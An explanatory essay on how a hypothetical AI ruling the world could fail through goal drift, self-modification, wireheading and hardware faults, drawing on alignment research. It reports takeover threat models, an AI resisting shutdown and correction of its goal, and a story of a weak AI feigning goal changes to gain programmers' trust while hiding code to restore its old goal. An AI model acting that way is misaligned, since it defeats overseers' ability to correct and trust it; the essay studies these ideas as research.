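# How an AI that rules the world could fail: goal drift, ontological crises, wireheading and internal breakdown

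## What a ruling AI is and what would count as its failure

A ruling AI is an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that holds the highest power in the world and that no rival can overrule. No such system exists. Researchers discuss it because some of them expect a sufficiently capable AI to reach that position, where nobody could correct its mistakes. Most of their writing is about how an AI might gain power and what it would then do to people. Far fewer researchers have asked how the AI itself could later fail, and whether people would outlive it.

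*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The concept is broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify, and the machine might enforce a few background conditions and stay almost invisible in daily life. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

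Read literally, this definition rules out internal failure, because the agency it describes can prevent every internal threat. But when Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable, he cites surveillance, mind control and other security technology. These are tools for stopping challengers, and neither a corrupted memory cell nor a goal that has slowly shifted is a challenger. The AI whose goal has shifted is also the one that would have to notice the shift. So an AI could defeat every rival and police every subject and still be unable to keep its own workings in order.

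Asking how a ruling AI could fail assumes that it has already taken over, which is a large assumption. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution against mistaking such scenarios for established forecasts, and point out that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the others. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect some form of takeover once AI can do all valuable work better than people. They argue that firms and states that keep relying on slow human decisions would lose to those that don't, and that an AI with almost any open-ended goal would have reason to seek power. They also think one AI would probably come to dominate, because software can be copied at no cost and run on all available hardware. People dispute these arguments about incentives, but it is fair to ask whether an AI's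 rule would last, however likely or unlikely a takeover is.

### Goals, utility and reward

Suppose engineers train an AI to keep a factory productive. After each shift, the AI receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The reward is higher when the factory makes more products without defects and lower when machines stand idle. Training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Now suppose that years later, by whatever route, the same AI governs the world.

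The AI's final goal is whatever it pursues for its own sake. Electricity, steel and even ruling the planet would be means to that goal. The final goal need not match what the engineers intended when they set up the reward. The AI may have come out of training with the goal of making products, keeping the machines moving, or keeping the reward number high. These goals would have led to much the same behaviour as long as it ran a single factory.

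A utility function defines a goal exactly by giving each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. If the factory AI's utility is the total of sound products ever made, it prefers a future with a billion products to one with a million, whatever else those futures contain. Under uncertainty, the standard rule is to weight each outcome's number by its probability and add the results. A plan certain to yield one million products scores one million, while a plan with a 60 per cent chance of two million, and otherwise none, scores 1.2 million, so the AI chooses the riskier plan. Utility differs from reward, which is a signal the system receives, because a utility function can rank states of the world that the AI will never observe.

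Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a mind able to run the world could care about factory output. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, only concerns which combinations are possible, and an AI that starts with one of them could still lose it within ten thousand years.

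### Where late failure falls among AI catastrophes

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts several dozen ways in which AI could end civilisation or kill everyone into a table. The rows are ordered by the AI's power, which also puts them in rough chronological order. The columns are ordered by agency: human error, terrorism or recklessness; the AI's own bugs and aims; conflicts between several agents; and cases with no agent.

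| Stage | Position of the AI | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Strong in some domains, unable to improve itself | A virus that takes over hardware worldwide; swarms of killer drones |
| Young AI | Slightly above human level, improving itself, with owners who may still switch it off | The AI stages a disaster to escape, or kills people to win world domination |
| Mature AI, ruling Earth | A singleton | The AI uses people as raw material for paperclips; the AI halts |
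| Mature AI, spread through the galaxy | A singleton on a far larger scale | Late philosophical problems; attack by an alien AI |

Late failure belongs in the bottom two rows of the column for the AI's errors and bugs. The paperclip maximiser is beside it in the singleton row, as an AI that works perfectly towards a goal nobody wanted. Turchin and Denkenberger call late failure "halting", after Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. They use the word loosely to cover a crash, an endless loop that looks like a stop from outside, and an AI that stops because it has finished its task. Turing's theorem supports their idea less than the shared name suggests, since people can prove whether many particular programs will stop.

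The scheme's dates are outdated. It places the singleton around 2100, based on a 2017 survey in which researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task in 45 years, whereas the forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collect for AI able to automate all labour run from 2027 to 2047. The order of the stages does not depend on these dates. A young AI is short of time and has enemies, so it must first survive and gather power, whatever its final goal. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent AI to behave almost alike early on. The AI's behaviour fully reflects its final goal only after takeover, and whether that goal holds matters little to anyone else until then.

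They count late halting among the underexplored risks and write that the field has generally ignored it. They call some risks "orphaned", meaning that they appear in the literature and then drop out of discussion because other risks are more fashionable or because groups of researchers are at odds. Late halting seems improbable to them, so they expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving system and the takeover, and to decline after that. They offer no calculation for this and leave the relative probabilities to future work.

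The gap seems to persist in recent work. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort every way AI could kill nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends the killing. The collapse of a ruler that people depended on would fall under "unintentional", but their story under that heading is about an automated economy that crowds people out. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, summarises the 2018 classification and then models six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control but not the breakdown of an AI already in control. Two papers are a small sample, and Chin deliberately chose commonly discussed risks, which partly explains the omission. Growiec and Prettner are an exception, because the last of their five failure modes is an AI that takes over, makes people dependent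 on it, and then stops working.

### What takeover changes

Software often fails, but someone outside the system usually notices and steps in. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a series of cases with progressively less of this protection. In the first, people can credibly punish the AI. In the second, they can't, but the AI must compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals either, and in the bleakest case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

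Countries have similar protections against one another's mistakes. A state that ruins its economy falls behind, and its neighbours may intervene. Its people may emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and better-run societies give its reformers a model. Bostrom observes that a bad singleton would have none of these protections: "All the eggs are in one basket." He says a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to lower the risk. That would help, but only for as long as the ruler wanted the variety.

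If an AI running a factory began to count defective products as sound, customers would complain and the engineers would retrain it. Once an AI rules the planet, nobody else has the power to act on such complaints, and according to Growiec and Prettner, it would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it.

The time span grows as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a world government without competitors, served by AI whose loyalty never wavers, could keep its constitution for an extremely long time, a prospect that researchers call lock-in. A long reign also gives rare faults time to occur. Let $h(t)$ be the ruler's chance of failing per year at time $t$, given that it has not failed yet. The probability that it still works after $T$ years is then

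$$e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}.$$

Growiec and Prettner use this formula for human survival, but it applies to any recurring risk. With a constant chance of one in 10,000 per year, the ruler has about a 1 per cent chance of failing in its first century and a 63 per cent chance of failing within 10,000 years, and eventual failure is certain. If the yearly chance starts at the same level but halves every century, the probability that it ever fails is about 1.4 per cent. So permanent stability depends less on how reliable the AI is at takeover than on whether its reliability keeps improving fast enough. Nobody has measured $h$ for such an AI, because none exists.

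Turchin and Denkenberger write that if the singleton halts, every system it controls stops working, possibly including critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs. If copies of one program run the world, they may also all share that program's flaws, even if having many copies protects well against random damage to any one machine.

### Whether the ruler fails, and who dies if it does

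A ruling AI fails if, without being defeated by an outside enemy, it stops effectively pursuing the final goal it held at takeover. By this standard, a paperclip maximiser that kills everyone has succeeded. A ruler can also fail while keeping all its power, for instance by losing interest in everything it governs. An AI that finishes its task is harder to classify. If the factory AI's goal were to fill one enormous order, it would halt once the order was complete. It would have achieved its goal, but anyone who relied on it would be as badly off as if it had crashed.

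The AI could fail in four ways. In an internal breakdown, hardware faults, software bugs or conflict between the AI's parts stop it or corrupt its goal. In goal drift, what the AI pursues changes as it learns, in a way that it did not choose and would have rejected beforehand. In an ontological crisis, the AI's picture of the world changes so much that it no longer contains the things the AI's goal refers to. In wireheading, the AI takes control of the signal that represents success, such as the factory's number, instead of achieving the success itself.

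What any of these would do to people depends on the kind of ruler they live under. Growiec and Prettner give a compact way to state the difference. Their caretaking ruler chooses human consumption $C(t)$ so as to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(C(t))\,dt,$$

which adds up the utility $u$ of what people consume at each moment, with later moments counting for less at the rate $\rho$. Whatever the economy does not use for consumption goes into new machines. The indifferent ruler solves the same problem with another good, $C^\dagger$, in place of $C$, and people have no need of that good. The factory AI that wants only more products is a ruler of this kind. Had its training left it with the goal of keeping the factory's customers alive and well, it would be a caretaker.

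A ruling AI that is indifferent to people may or may not kill them quickly. In Growiec and Prettner's model, nobody survives the takeover, because the AI uses everything people live on to make $C^\dagger$. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that moves its work into space and leaves people much as they are now, except that a guard stops them from building a second AI. People would then survive until one of the AI's projects, such as a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, happened to shade the Earth.

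The same fault can therefore have opposite effects. If a caretaker halts, it stops supplying people who may no longer know how to feed themselves. An indifferent ruler that halts harms no one if everybody is already dead, and could free any people who still farm for themselves. Goal drift can turn a caretaker into an indifferent ruler, but it might only switch an indifferent ruler from one useless product to another.

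This is why the chance that the ruler fails has to stay separate from the chance that people die of it, and in published estimates the two can run together. Growiec and Prettner put the probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent loss of power, at

$$p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that AI able to automate all labour arrives, $p_2$ that it then takes over, $p_3$ that its goals are wrong from the start, and $p_4$ that an AI with good goals cannot correct them when they later go wrong. As an illustration, if each is one half, the total chance of doom is about 19 per cent, and a third of that comes from AIs that began with good goals. The second term counts every such later failure as doom. But Growiec and Prettner include an AI that stops working among these failures, and they say this may or may not threaten humanity's existence, depending on the state of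 the world when it stops.

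## Why an AI would try to keep its goals, and when it would not

An AI that can rewrite its own program can also rewrite its final goal. Once it rules the world, nobody else can prevent or reverse the change. Many researchers expect the AI to leave its goal alone, because a goal is usually less likely to be achieved once the AI stops pursuing it. That argument holds only for some kinds of agent.

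### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost every sufficiently capable system will protect its utility function, whatever that function is. He counts this among several drives that help with nearly any goal, such as self-protection and acquiring resources. In the talk version of the paper, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. He warns that unless engineers design it very carefully, it will try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

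Suppose the factory AI, whose utility is the total number of sound products ever made, considers caring about forests instead. It can only compare the two goals by the standard of the goal it already holds, so it asks which choice will lead to more products. A future self that cared about forests would close factories to make room for trees, so the AI keeps its goal. Forests might be worthier or easier to look after, but neither fact adds any products. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives the same reasoning for a paperclip maximiser that wonders about preserving ecosystems. The same reasoning applies to copies and successors. If the factory AI handed over the government to a newer model, it would want that model to care about products too.

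Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) lists three that he proposed. First, an agent might have a preference about the form of its own utility function. Second, storing the function might use resources that the agent needs elsewhere. For example, an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false could settle the conjecture, delete the half of its goal that no longer applies, and behave as before. Third, changing its goal might make other agents treat the AI better, which is the case the paper develops at length.

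People often ask why such an intelligent machine wouldn't notice that its goal is silly. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström this, he replied that an AI that gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. Häggström admits that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal of this kind. The reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent will act on them once it knows them.

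He is sceptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out. If it does hold, ruling the world wouldn't stop an AI from changing its goals, because the change doesn't require an outsider. People wouldn't necessarily benefit either. Following Bostrom, Häggström notes that if the true morality were simply to maximise pleasure, a converted AI would have strong reasons to turn human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

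### Three ways for an agent to value its future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and found that the argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future. At each time step $t$ in their model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will hold at the next step. It keeps its goal by choosing $u_{t+1}=u_t$. The world responds to each action, and $h_t$ is the history of actions and responses so far. Every utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, what happens ten steps from now counts about 35 per cent as much as what happens now.

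The agent can adopt any utility function at any step. Everitt and his co-authors deliberately give it more freedom than any real system has. If an agent that could make any change would still keep its goal, more limited agents of the same kind should also be safe.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will hold by then. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right].$$

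An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both score the whole future with the function they hold now, so they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\right].$$

The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy, or rule for choosing moves, will stay in effect however it rewrites itself, while the realistic agent knows that the rewritten version will choose the moves.

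Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives every history the highest possible score. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that honest play earns 0.6 a step on average. A constant amount $c$ per step adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$, so honest play is worth 6. After the rewrite the AI has no reason to play well, and by its original standard it might earn only 0.05 a step. Counting from the first step after the rewrite, the agents value their two options like this:

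| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Whose moves the agent expects | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will hold at each later step | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its rewritten self's | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself, as Everitt and colleagues prove in general in their Theorem 14. Always switching to "return 1" has the value $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can do better because no step can score above 1. Afterwards the agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, or it may not mind being shut down; the theorem doesn't establish which.

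The ignorant agent is indifferent to how it is modified. According to Theorem 15, it values two policies equally if they make the same moves, even if they modify the agent differently. It doesn't want to damage itself, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. An ignorant ruler might delete part of its goal to free some memory, expecting to govern just as before.

Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later version it turns itself into will choose actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first version would have chosen in the same situation. To prove this, suppose the agent has chosen well so far and considers a successor that would act worse than the original after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, this successor has a strictly lower expected value than one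 that acts as the original would. An optimal agent won't choose it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

A realistic agent can still modify itself, for instance to run its calculations faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true even of ignorant agents. Theorem 16 applies to every optimal policy, so the agent can't damage itself by choosing carelessly between options that look equally good.

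Everitt and colleagues conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless to an agent's original goal if and only if the agent foresees what its modifications will do and judges the results by its present utility function. If the designers got that goal wrong and try to correct it, such an agent will resist. If they meant the goal to improve as the agent learned more about human values, the agent will want to stop the learning, because any replacement goal looks worse when judged by its present function. It may also stop trying unfamiliar actions, since these usually lower its expected utility. It could then be stuck with false beliefs about the world, so a ruler of this kind might keep its goal intact and still pursue it badly.

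The theorem has gaps that matter more over a long reign. It covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a modified version might still act badly in a situation that should never have come up. It also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would rewrite it. It doesn't cover changes that somebody or something else makes to the agent, or interference with the incoming reward, which changes the utility function's input but not the function itself.

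### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, having good reasons for the ends themselves. Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to any agent, whatever its goals. But they argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take suitable means to any goal the agent has.

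If the factory AI drops its goal on Monday night and lets the machines stand idle on Tuesday, it never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. It makes products on Monday, while it still wants them, and stops only once it no longer does.

One reply is that the AI made its mistake on Monday night, when it still wanted products, including Tuesday's, and keeping the goal was a necessary means to getting them. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes, because the agent won't then be failing at anything it is trying to do.

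This answer works only if an agent cares about a goal's success only during the time it has the goal. People often care about what happens after that. A parent who buys life insurance wants the children to have money when the parent is dead and no longer wants anything. Similarly, the factory AI's utility function counts every product ever made, including those made after the AI has changed or ceased to exist. The products lost on Tuesday therefore count against Monday's decision, and a realistic agent takes that loss into account when it decides.

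The dispute therefore depends on what it means for an AI to "have a goal". If the AI cares only about the current step, it has no reason to protect its goal, because rewriting the goal affects only later steps. If it scores each moment by whatever goal it has at that moment, it is hedonistic and has a reason to switch to a goal that is easy to satisfy. Omohundro's argument holds only if the AI scores the whole future by its present goal.

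Whether an agent keeps its goal also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose somebody offers the realistic chess AI one perfect step, worth 1 instead of 0.6, in exchange for its goal. Each step after that will be worth only 0.05. With $\gamma=0.9$, accepting the offer is worth 1.45 and keeping the goal is worth 6, so the AI refuses. But if $\gamma$ is below about 0.42, the AI gives up its goal for a small immediate gain, even though it judges the offer by that same goal.

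Southan, Ward and Semler's claim is about what rationality requires, and an AI could preserve its goals even if rationality didn't require it to. Their objection does undercut attempts to derive goal preservation from intelligence alone. Predicting what a particular AI would do requires knowing how its preferences work, and the fact that an AI had taken over the world would be some evidence about that. Taking over the world usually means accepting losses and risks now for benefits later, so an AI that cared only about the next moment would probably never have tried. A ruling AI therefore probably looks far ahead. This is weaker evidence that it would judge the future by its present goal, since a hedonistic agent might also seize power, to make sure that nobody ever changed its utility function back.

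Other philosophers have asked how widely the argument applies. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are random and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality still biases the agent towards choices that preserve its desires. But a bias only makes those choices more likely, which is not enough for a goal that has to last for thousands of years. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that arguments like Bostrom's assume an agent has reason to do what promotes its goal, and so need an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin considers two existing accounts, one based on raising the goal's probability and one based on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the conclusion.

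### Changing a goal to influence others

A realistic agent will give up its goal if doing so serves that goal. Miller and colleagues describe many such cases, and nearly all of them depend on other agents reacting to the AI's goal.

An AI can sometimes serve its current goals better by visibly changing them. Suppose it promises Alice a reward if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, giving her the reward would only leave the AI worse off, so Alice expects it to break its promise and doesn't cooperate. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and the AI does better even by its old utility function. The same method makes threats believable. It can also help in bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or get nothing, one that would visibly rather get nothing than accept less than 80 will probably get 80,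 although two such agents would both get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could even make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

Häggström imagines a cruder kind of pressure, in which a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's code orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it, along with every paperclip the stronger AI comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser gives up its goal of making them. According to Häggström, this works on an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory, the two classical theories of rational choice. It seems not to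 work on one that follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach that some researchers developed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that cover most such changes. The AI must expect the change to serve its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the most powerful agent to keep its goal, because it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it. A ruling AI doesn't need Alice's trust if it can compel her, and no stronger AI can issue it an ultimatum. It therefore loses most of its strategic reasons for changing its goal once it takes over.

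The changes an AI made on its way to power don't disappear, however. Miller and colleagues open with a story about a paperclip maximiser that is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. To win their trust, it gives equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Later it adds human flourishing, giving each goal a third of the weight, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check this. When it becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But it can't be sure that its earlier self was sincere, because that self would have gained even more by changing its goal, winning people's trust, and hiding a virus that would restore the old goal once the danger had passed. The AI searches itself for such a virus and worries that its memories may be false.

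An AI ruler with a virus like this in its code would fail by the standard of the goal it held at takeover, even without a rival. To the people living under it, the change would look like a caretaker suddenly turning into a paperclip maximiser. The AI has good reason to look for the virus, but the earlier version of itself that hid it knew the code well and wanted it to stay hidden.

An AI can also make a series of sensible changes to its goal and end up with one that is terrible by the standard of its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and adopt a shared goal, which weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 60 units of each product, while adopting the third AI's goal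 would yield 200 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, war scores 60 and adopting the new goal scores 100, so they adopt it, and the former paperclip maximiser, which agreed to both changes, now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

When it first changed its goal, it could have protected itself by adding a rule that any later change must also be an improvement by its original goal. But if the rule made it easier to drop the thumbtacks later, the thumbtack maximiser would have had less reason to trust it. An AI that rules alone doesn't need such bargains. If a group of AIs rules as one, its shared goal may itself be the result of a bargain, and the members can go on bargaining after taking over.

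Two of the strategic reasons might still apply after the AI has no rivals left on Earth. Miller and colleagues suggest that a ruling AI may expect to meet equals from other civilisations one day, and that they could infer what it values from how it has treated life on Earth. That gives it some reason to adjust its goal, or at least its behaviour, long before it meets anyone. The strength of this reason depends on the likelihood of such a meeting, which nobody knows.

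The other is Pascal's mugging, in which somebody with no visible power makes an enormous threat. A stranger tells the paperclip maximiser that he controls the universe and will destroy $10^{20}$ paperclips unless he gets a small payment. Even if the AI gives this a probability of only $10^{-12}$, its expected loss from refusing is 100 million paperclips, so it pays. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI might change its utility function to become immune. But once somebody has made the threat, paying is the right response by its present function, so immunity helps only if it discourages people from trying. A ruler that can stop people from sending such threats has an easier remedy that doesn't require changing its goal.

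### Trusting a rewritten version of oneself

A realistic agent has to predict what its rewritten self would do, which is difficult when the rewrite is an improvement. If the chess AI could predict every move of a better player, it would already play as well as that player. So an AI that wants to become more intelligent has to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The AI needs a general reason to believe that whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

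An AI would be safest rewriting itself only when it could prove that the change served its goals. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical agent, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, found that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it hard for a simple proof-based agent to approve a successor whose reasoning is as strong as its own.

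The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Take a system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and can describe its own proofs. One might hope to prove, within the system, that everything it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible unless the system is inconsistent. If the system proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" for some statement $P$, then it already proves $P$ itself. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable in the system" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves", Löb's theorem is:

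$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

A system that vouched for all its own proofs would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". If $L$ is provable, the system also proves that $L$ is provable, and by combining the two it proves $P$. This reasoning can take place inside the system, so the system proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$ is provable". With the added assumption that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, the system proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$", which is equivalent to $L$. So $L$ is provable, and $P$ follows.

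Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a system $T$, that its action will achieve its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses $T$, but runs on faster hardware. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "the successor has proved in $T$ that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal". By Löb's theorem, the agent can take this step only for actions that it can already prove will achieve the goal. It can't prove this in advance for every action a faster reasoner might discover, so it can't approve the successor, even though it relies on proofs in $T$ for its own actions.

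The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, if $T$ is strong enough to prove that those axioms are sound. That successor could approve an even weaker one, and so on. An agent that starts a hundred levels up could approve a hundred generations, each able to prove less than the one before, and the last could not approve any successor. An agent that refuses to build successors has the same problem of trust with its own future self, because tomorrow's version will have made new observations and today's version can't foresee what it will do.

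Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but considered them only a partial solution. The obstacle concerns only what an agent can prove about a successor, and a successor that the agent can't approve might still serve the goal well. Engineers who replace one version of an AI with the next don't ask for such proofs. They run tests and accept some risk, and a ruling AI could do the same.

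To accept risk in a principled way, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013) proved that a system can assign such probabilities and know its own assignments to any precision short of perfect. One example is the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below one half". If the system gave it 0.8, it would know that the probability is above one half, so the sentence would be false and should get 0. If the system gave it 0.2, the sentence would be true and should get 1. The only stable answer is exactly one half, and the system avoids the contradiction because it remains uncertain whether the number is exactly one half or very slightly less. But no computer program can calculate the whole assignment, so the result shows only that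 this kind of self-knowledge is consistent.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method that a computer could, in principle, use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The program treats its probabilities as prices at which traders can bet on the statements, and it sets the prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The program learns to trust its future self. Assuming that its later version will give a statement a probability above 70 per cent, it now gives the statement at least about 70 per cent. It also comes to believe that its axioms won't lead to a contradiction in proofs of any practical length, even though it hasn't proved them consistent.

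Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for the proof-based agent. The program can have it, but the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the program may make serious mistakes before then. The method is also far too slow for practical use. Finally, the guarantee covers only the beliefs that the same program will hold after more thinking. An AI that redesigns itself has to trust a different program, including that program's goal and choices as well as its beliefs.

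Trust based on probability also leaves some risk in every rewrite, and over a long reign these risks accumulate as a yearly chance of failure does. A ruler can limit them by rewriting itself less often or by steadily getting better at checking its successors. It can't count on a later version to correct a mistake, because a successor with a slightly different goal will judge the future by that goal. If the successor is a realistic agent, it will protect the altered goal as carefully as its predecessors protected the original.

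## Hardware faults, software bugs and conflict between the AI's parts

An AI that judges the whole future by its present goal won't choose to change that goal unless the change serves the present goal. But the goal can also change by accident, because the AI has to store it in a physical medium, and any medium can fail. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a ruling AI that depends on one central computer, where the decay of a single atom flips a bit in the description of the goal, turning a 0 into a 1. If that bit held the plus sign in front of the factory AI's count of sound products, the AI would start to prefer futures with as few sound products as possible.

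### Majority votes

Engineers deal with flipped bits by error correction, which means storing or computing something redundantly so that they can detect and repair random faults. In the simplest scheme, a computer keeps several copies of each bit and goes by the majority. Suppose that each copy has a probability $p$ of being wrong at the moment of the vote, and that the copies fail independently. A vote among three copies goes wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has the probability

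$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

If $p$ is 0.01, this is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, which happens about 1 time in 100,000. Each further pair of copies makes failure roughly thirty times less likely.

A fault such as a mistake in the program that writes all the copies could also hit every copy at once, with a probability of, say, 0.001. The vote can't correct this fault, because all the copies agree on the wrong answer.

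| Copies | Chance of failure, independent faults only | Chance of failure with the shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.0010003 |

With five or more copies, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, and a million copies would still fail 1 time in 1,000. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) derives the same kind of floor on the failure rate for copies of a language model that vote on an answer. In its simplest example, the floor is $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that one copy fails and $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies' failures. A failure rate of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1 give a floor of 0.001, as in the table.

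So a ruling AI can make independent faults as rare as it likes, at a modest price. Shared faults need some other remedy.

### Wrong results that nobody notices

A faulty processor can also calculate a wrong value without any error signal, and the program then stores and uses it. This is called silent data corruption, and it already happens in the training of large AI models. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4 per cent of the unexpected chip interruptions in the training of Meta's Llama 3 to it. Google's Gemini team estimated that it could affect their training every week or two. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), such errors can get past the hardware's error-correcting codes and stay hidden for long periods.

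In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) damaged the training of two small language models to see which errors last. At 1 per cent of the training steps, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers in one part of the calculation. Most kinds of error during the model's forward calculation caused a large jump in its mistakes, which later training gradually smoothed out. Errors in the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to barely showed at the time but left the greatest lasting damage.

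A ruling AI would face this risk for as long as it kept learning. Backup copies wouldn't help, since each one would preserve the damaged numbers. Xia and colleagues tested a remedy that performs the most sensitive calculation twice, compares the results, and uses lighter checks elsewhere. On two somewhat larger models, it kept training close to a fault-free run and added only 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time.

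### Reliable computation and storage for a billion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives the most detailed argument that an AI ruler could overcome random faults. It examines how long an institution run by artificial general intelligence could keep pursuing its original goals. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

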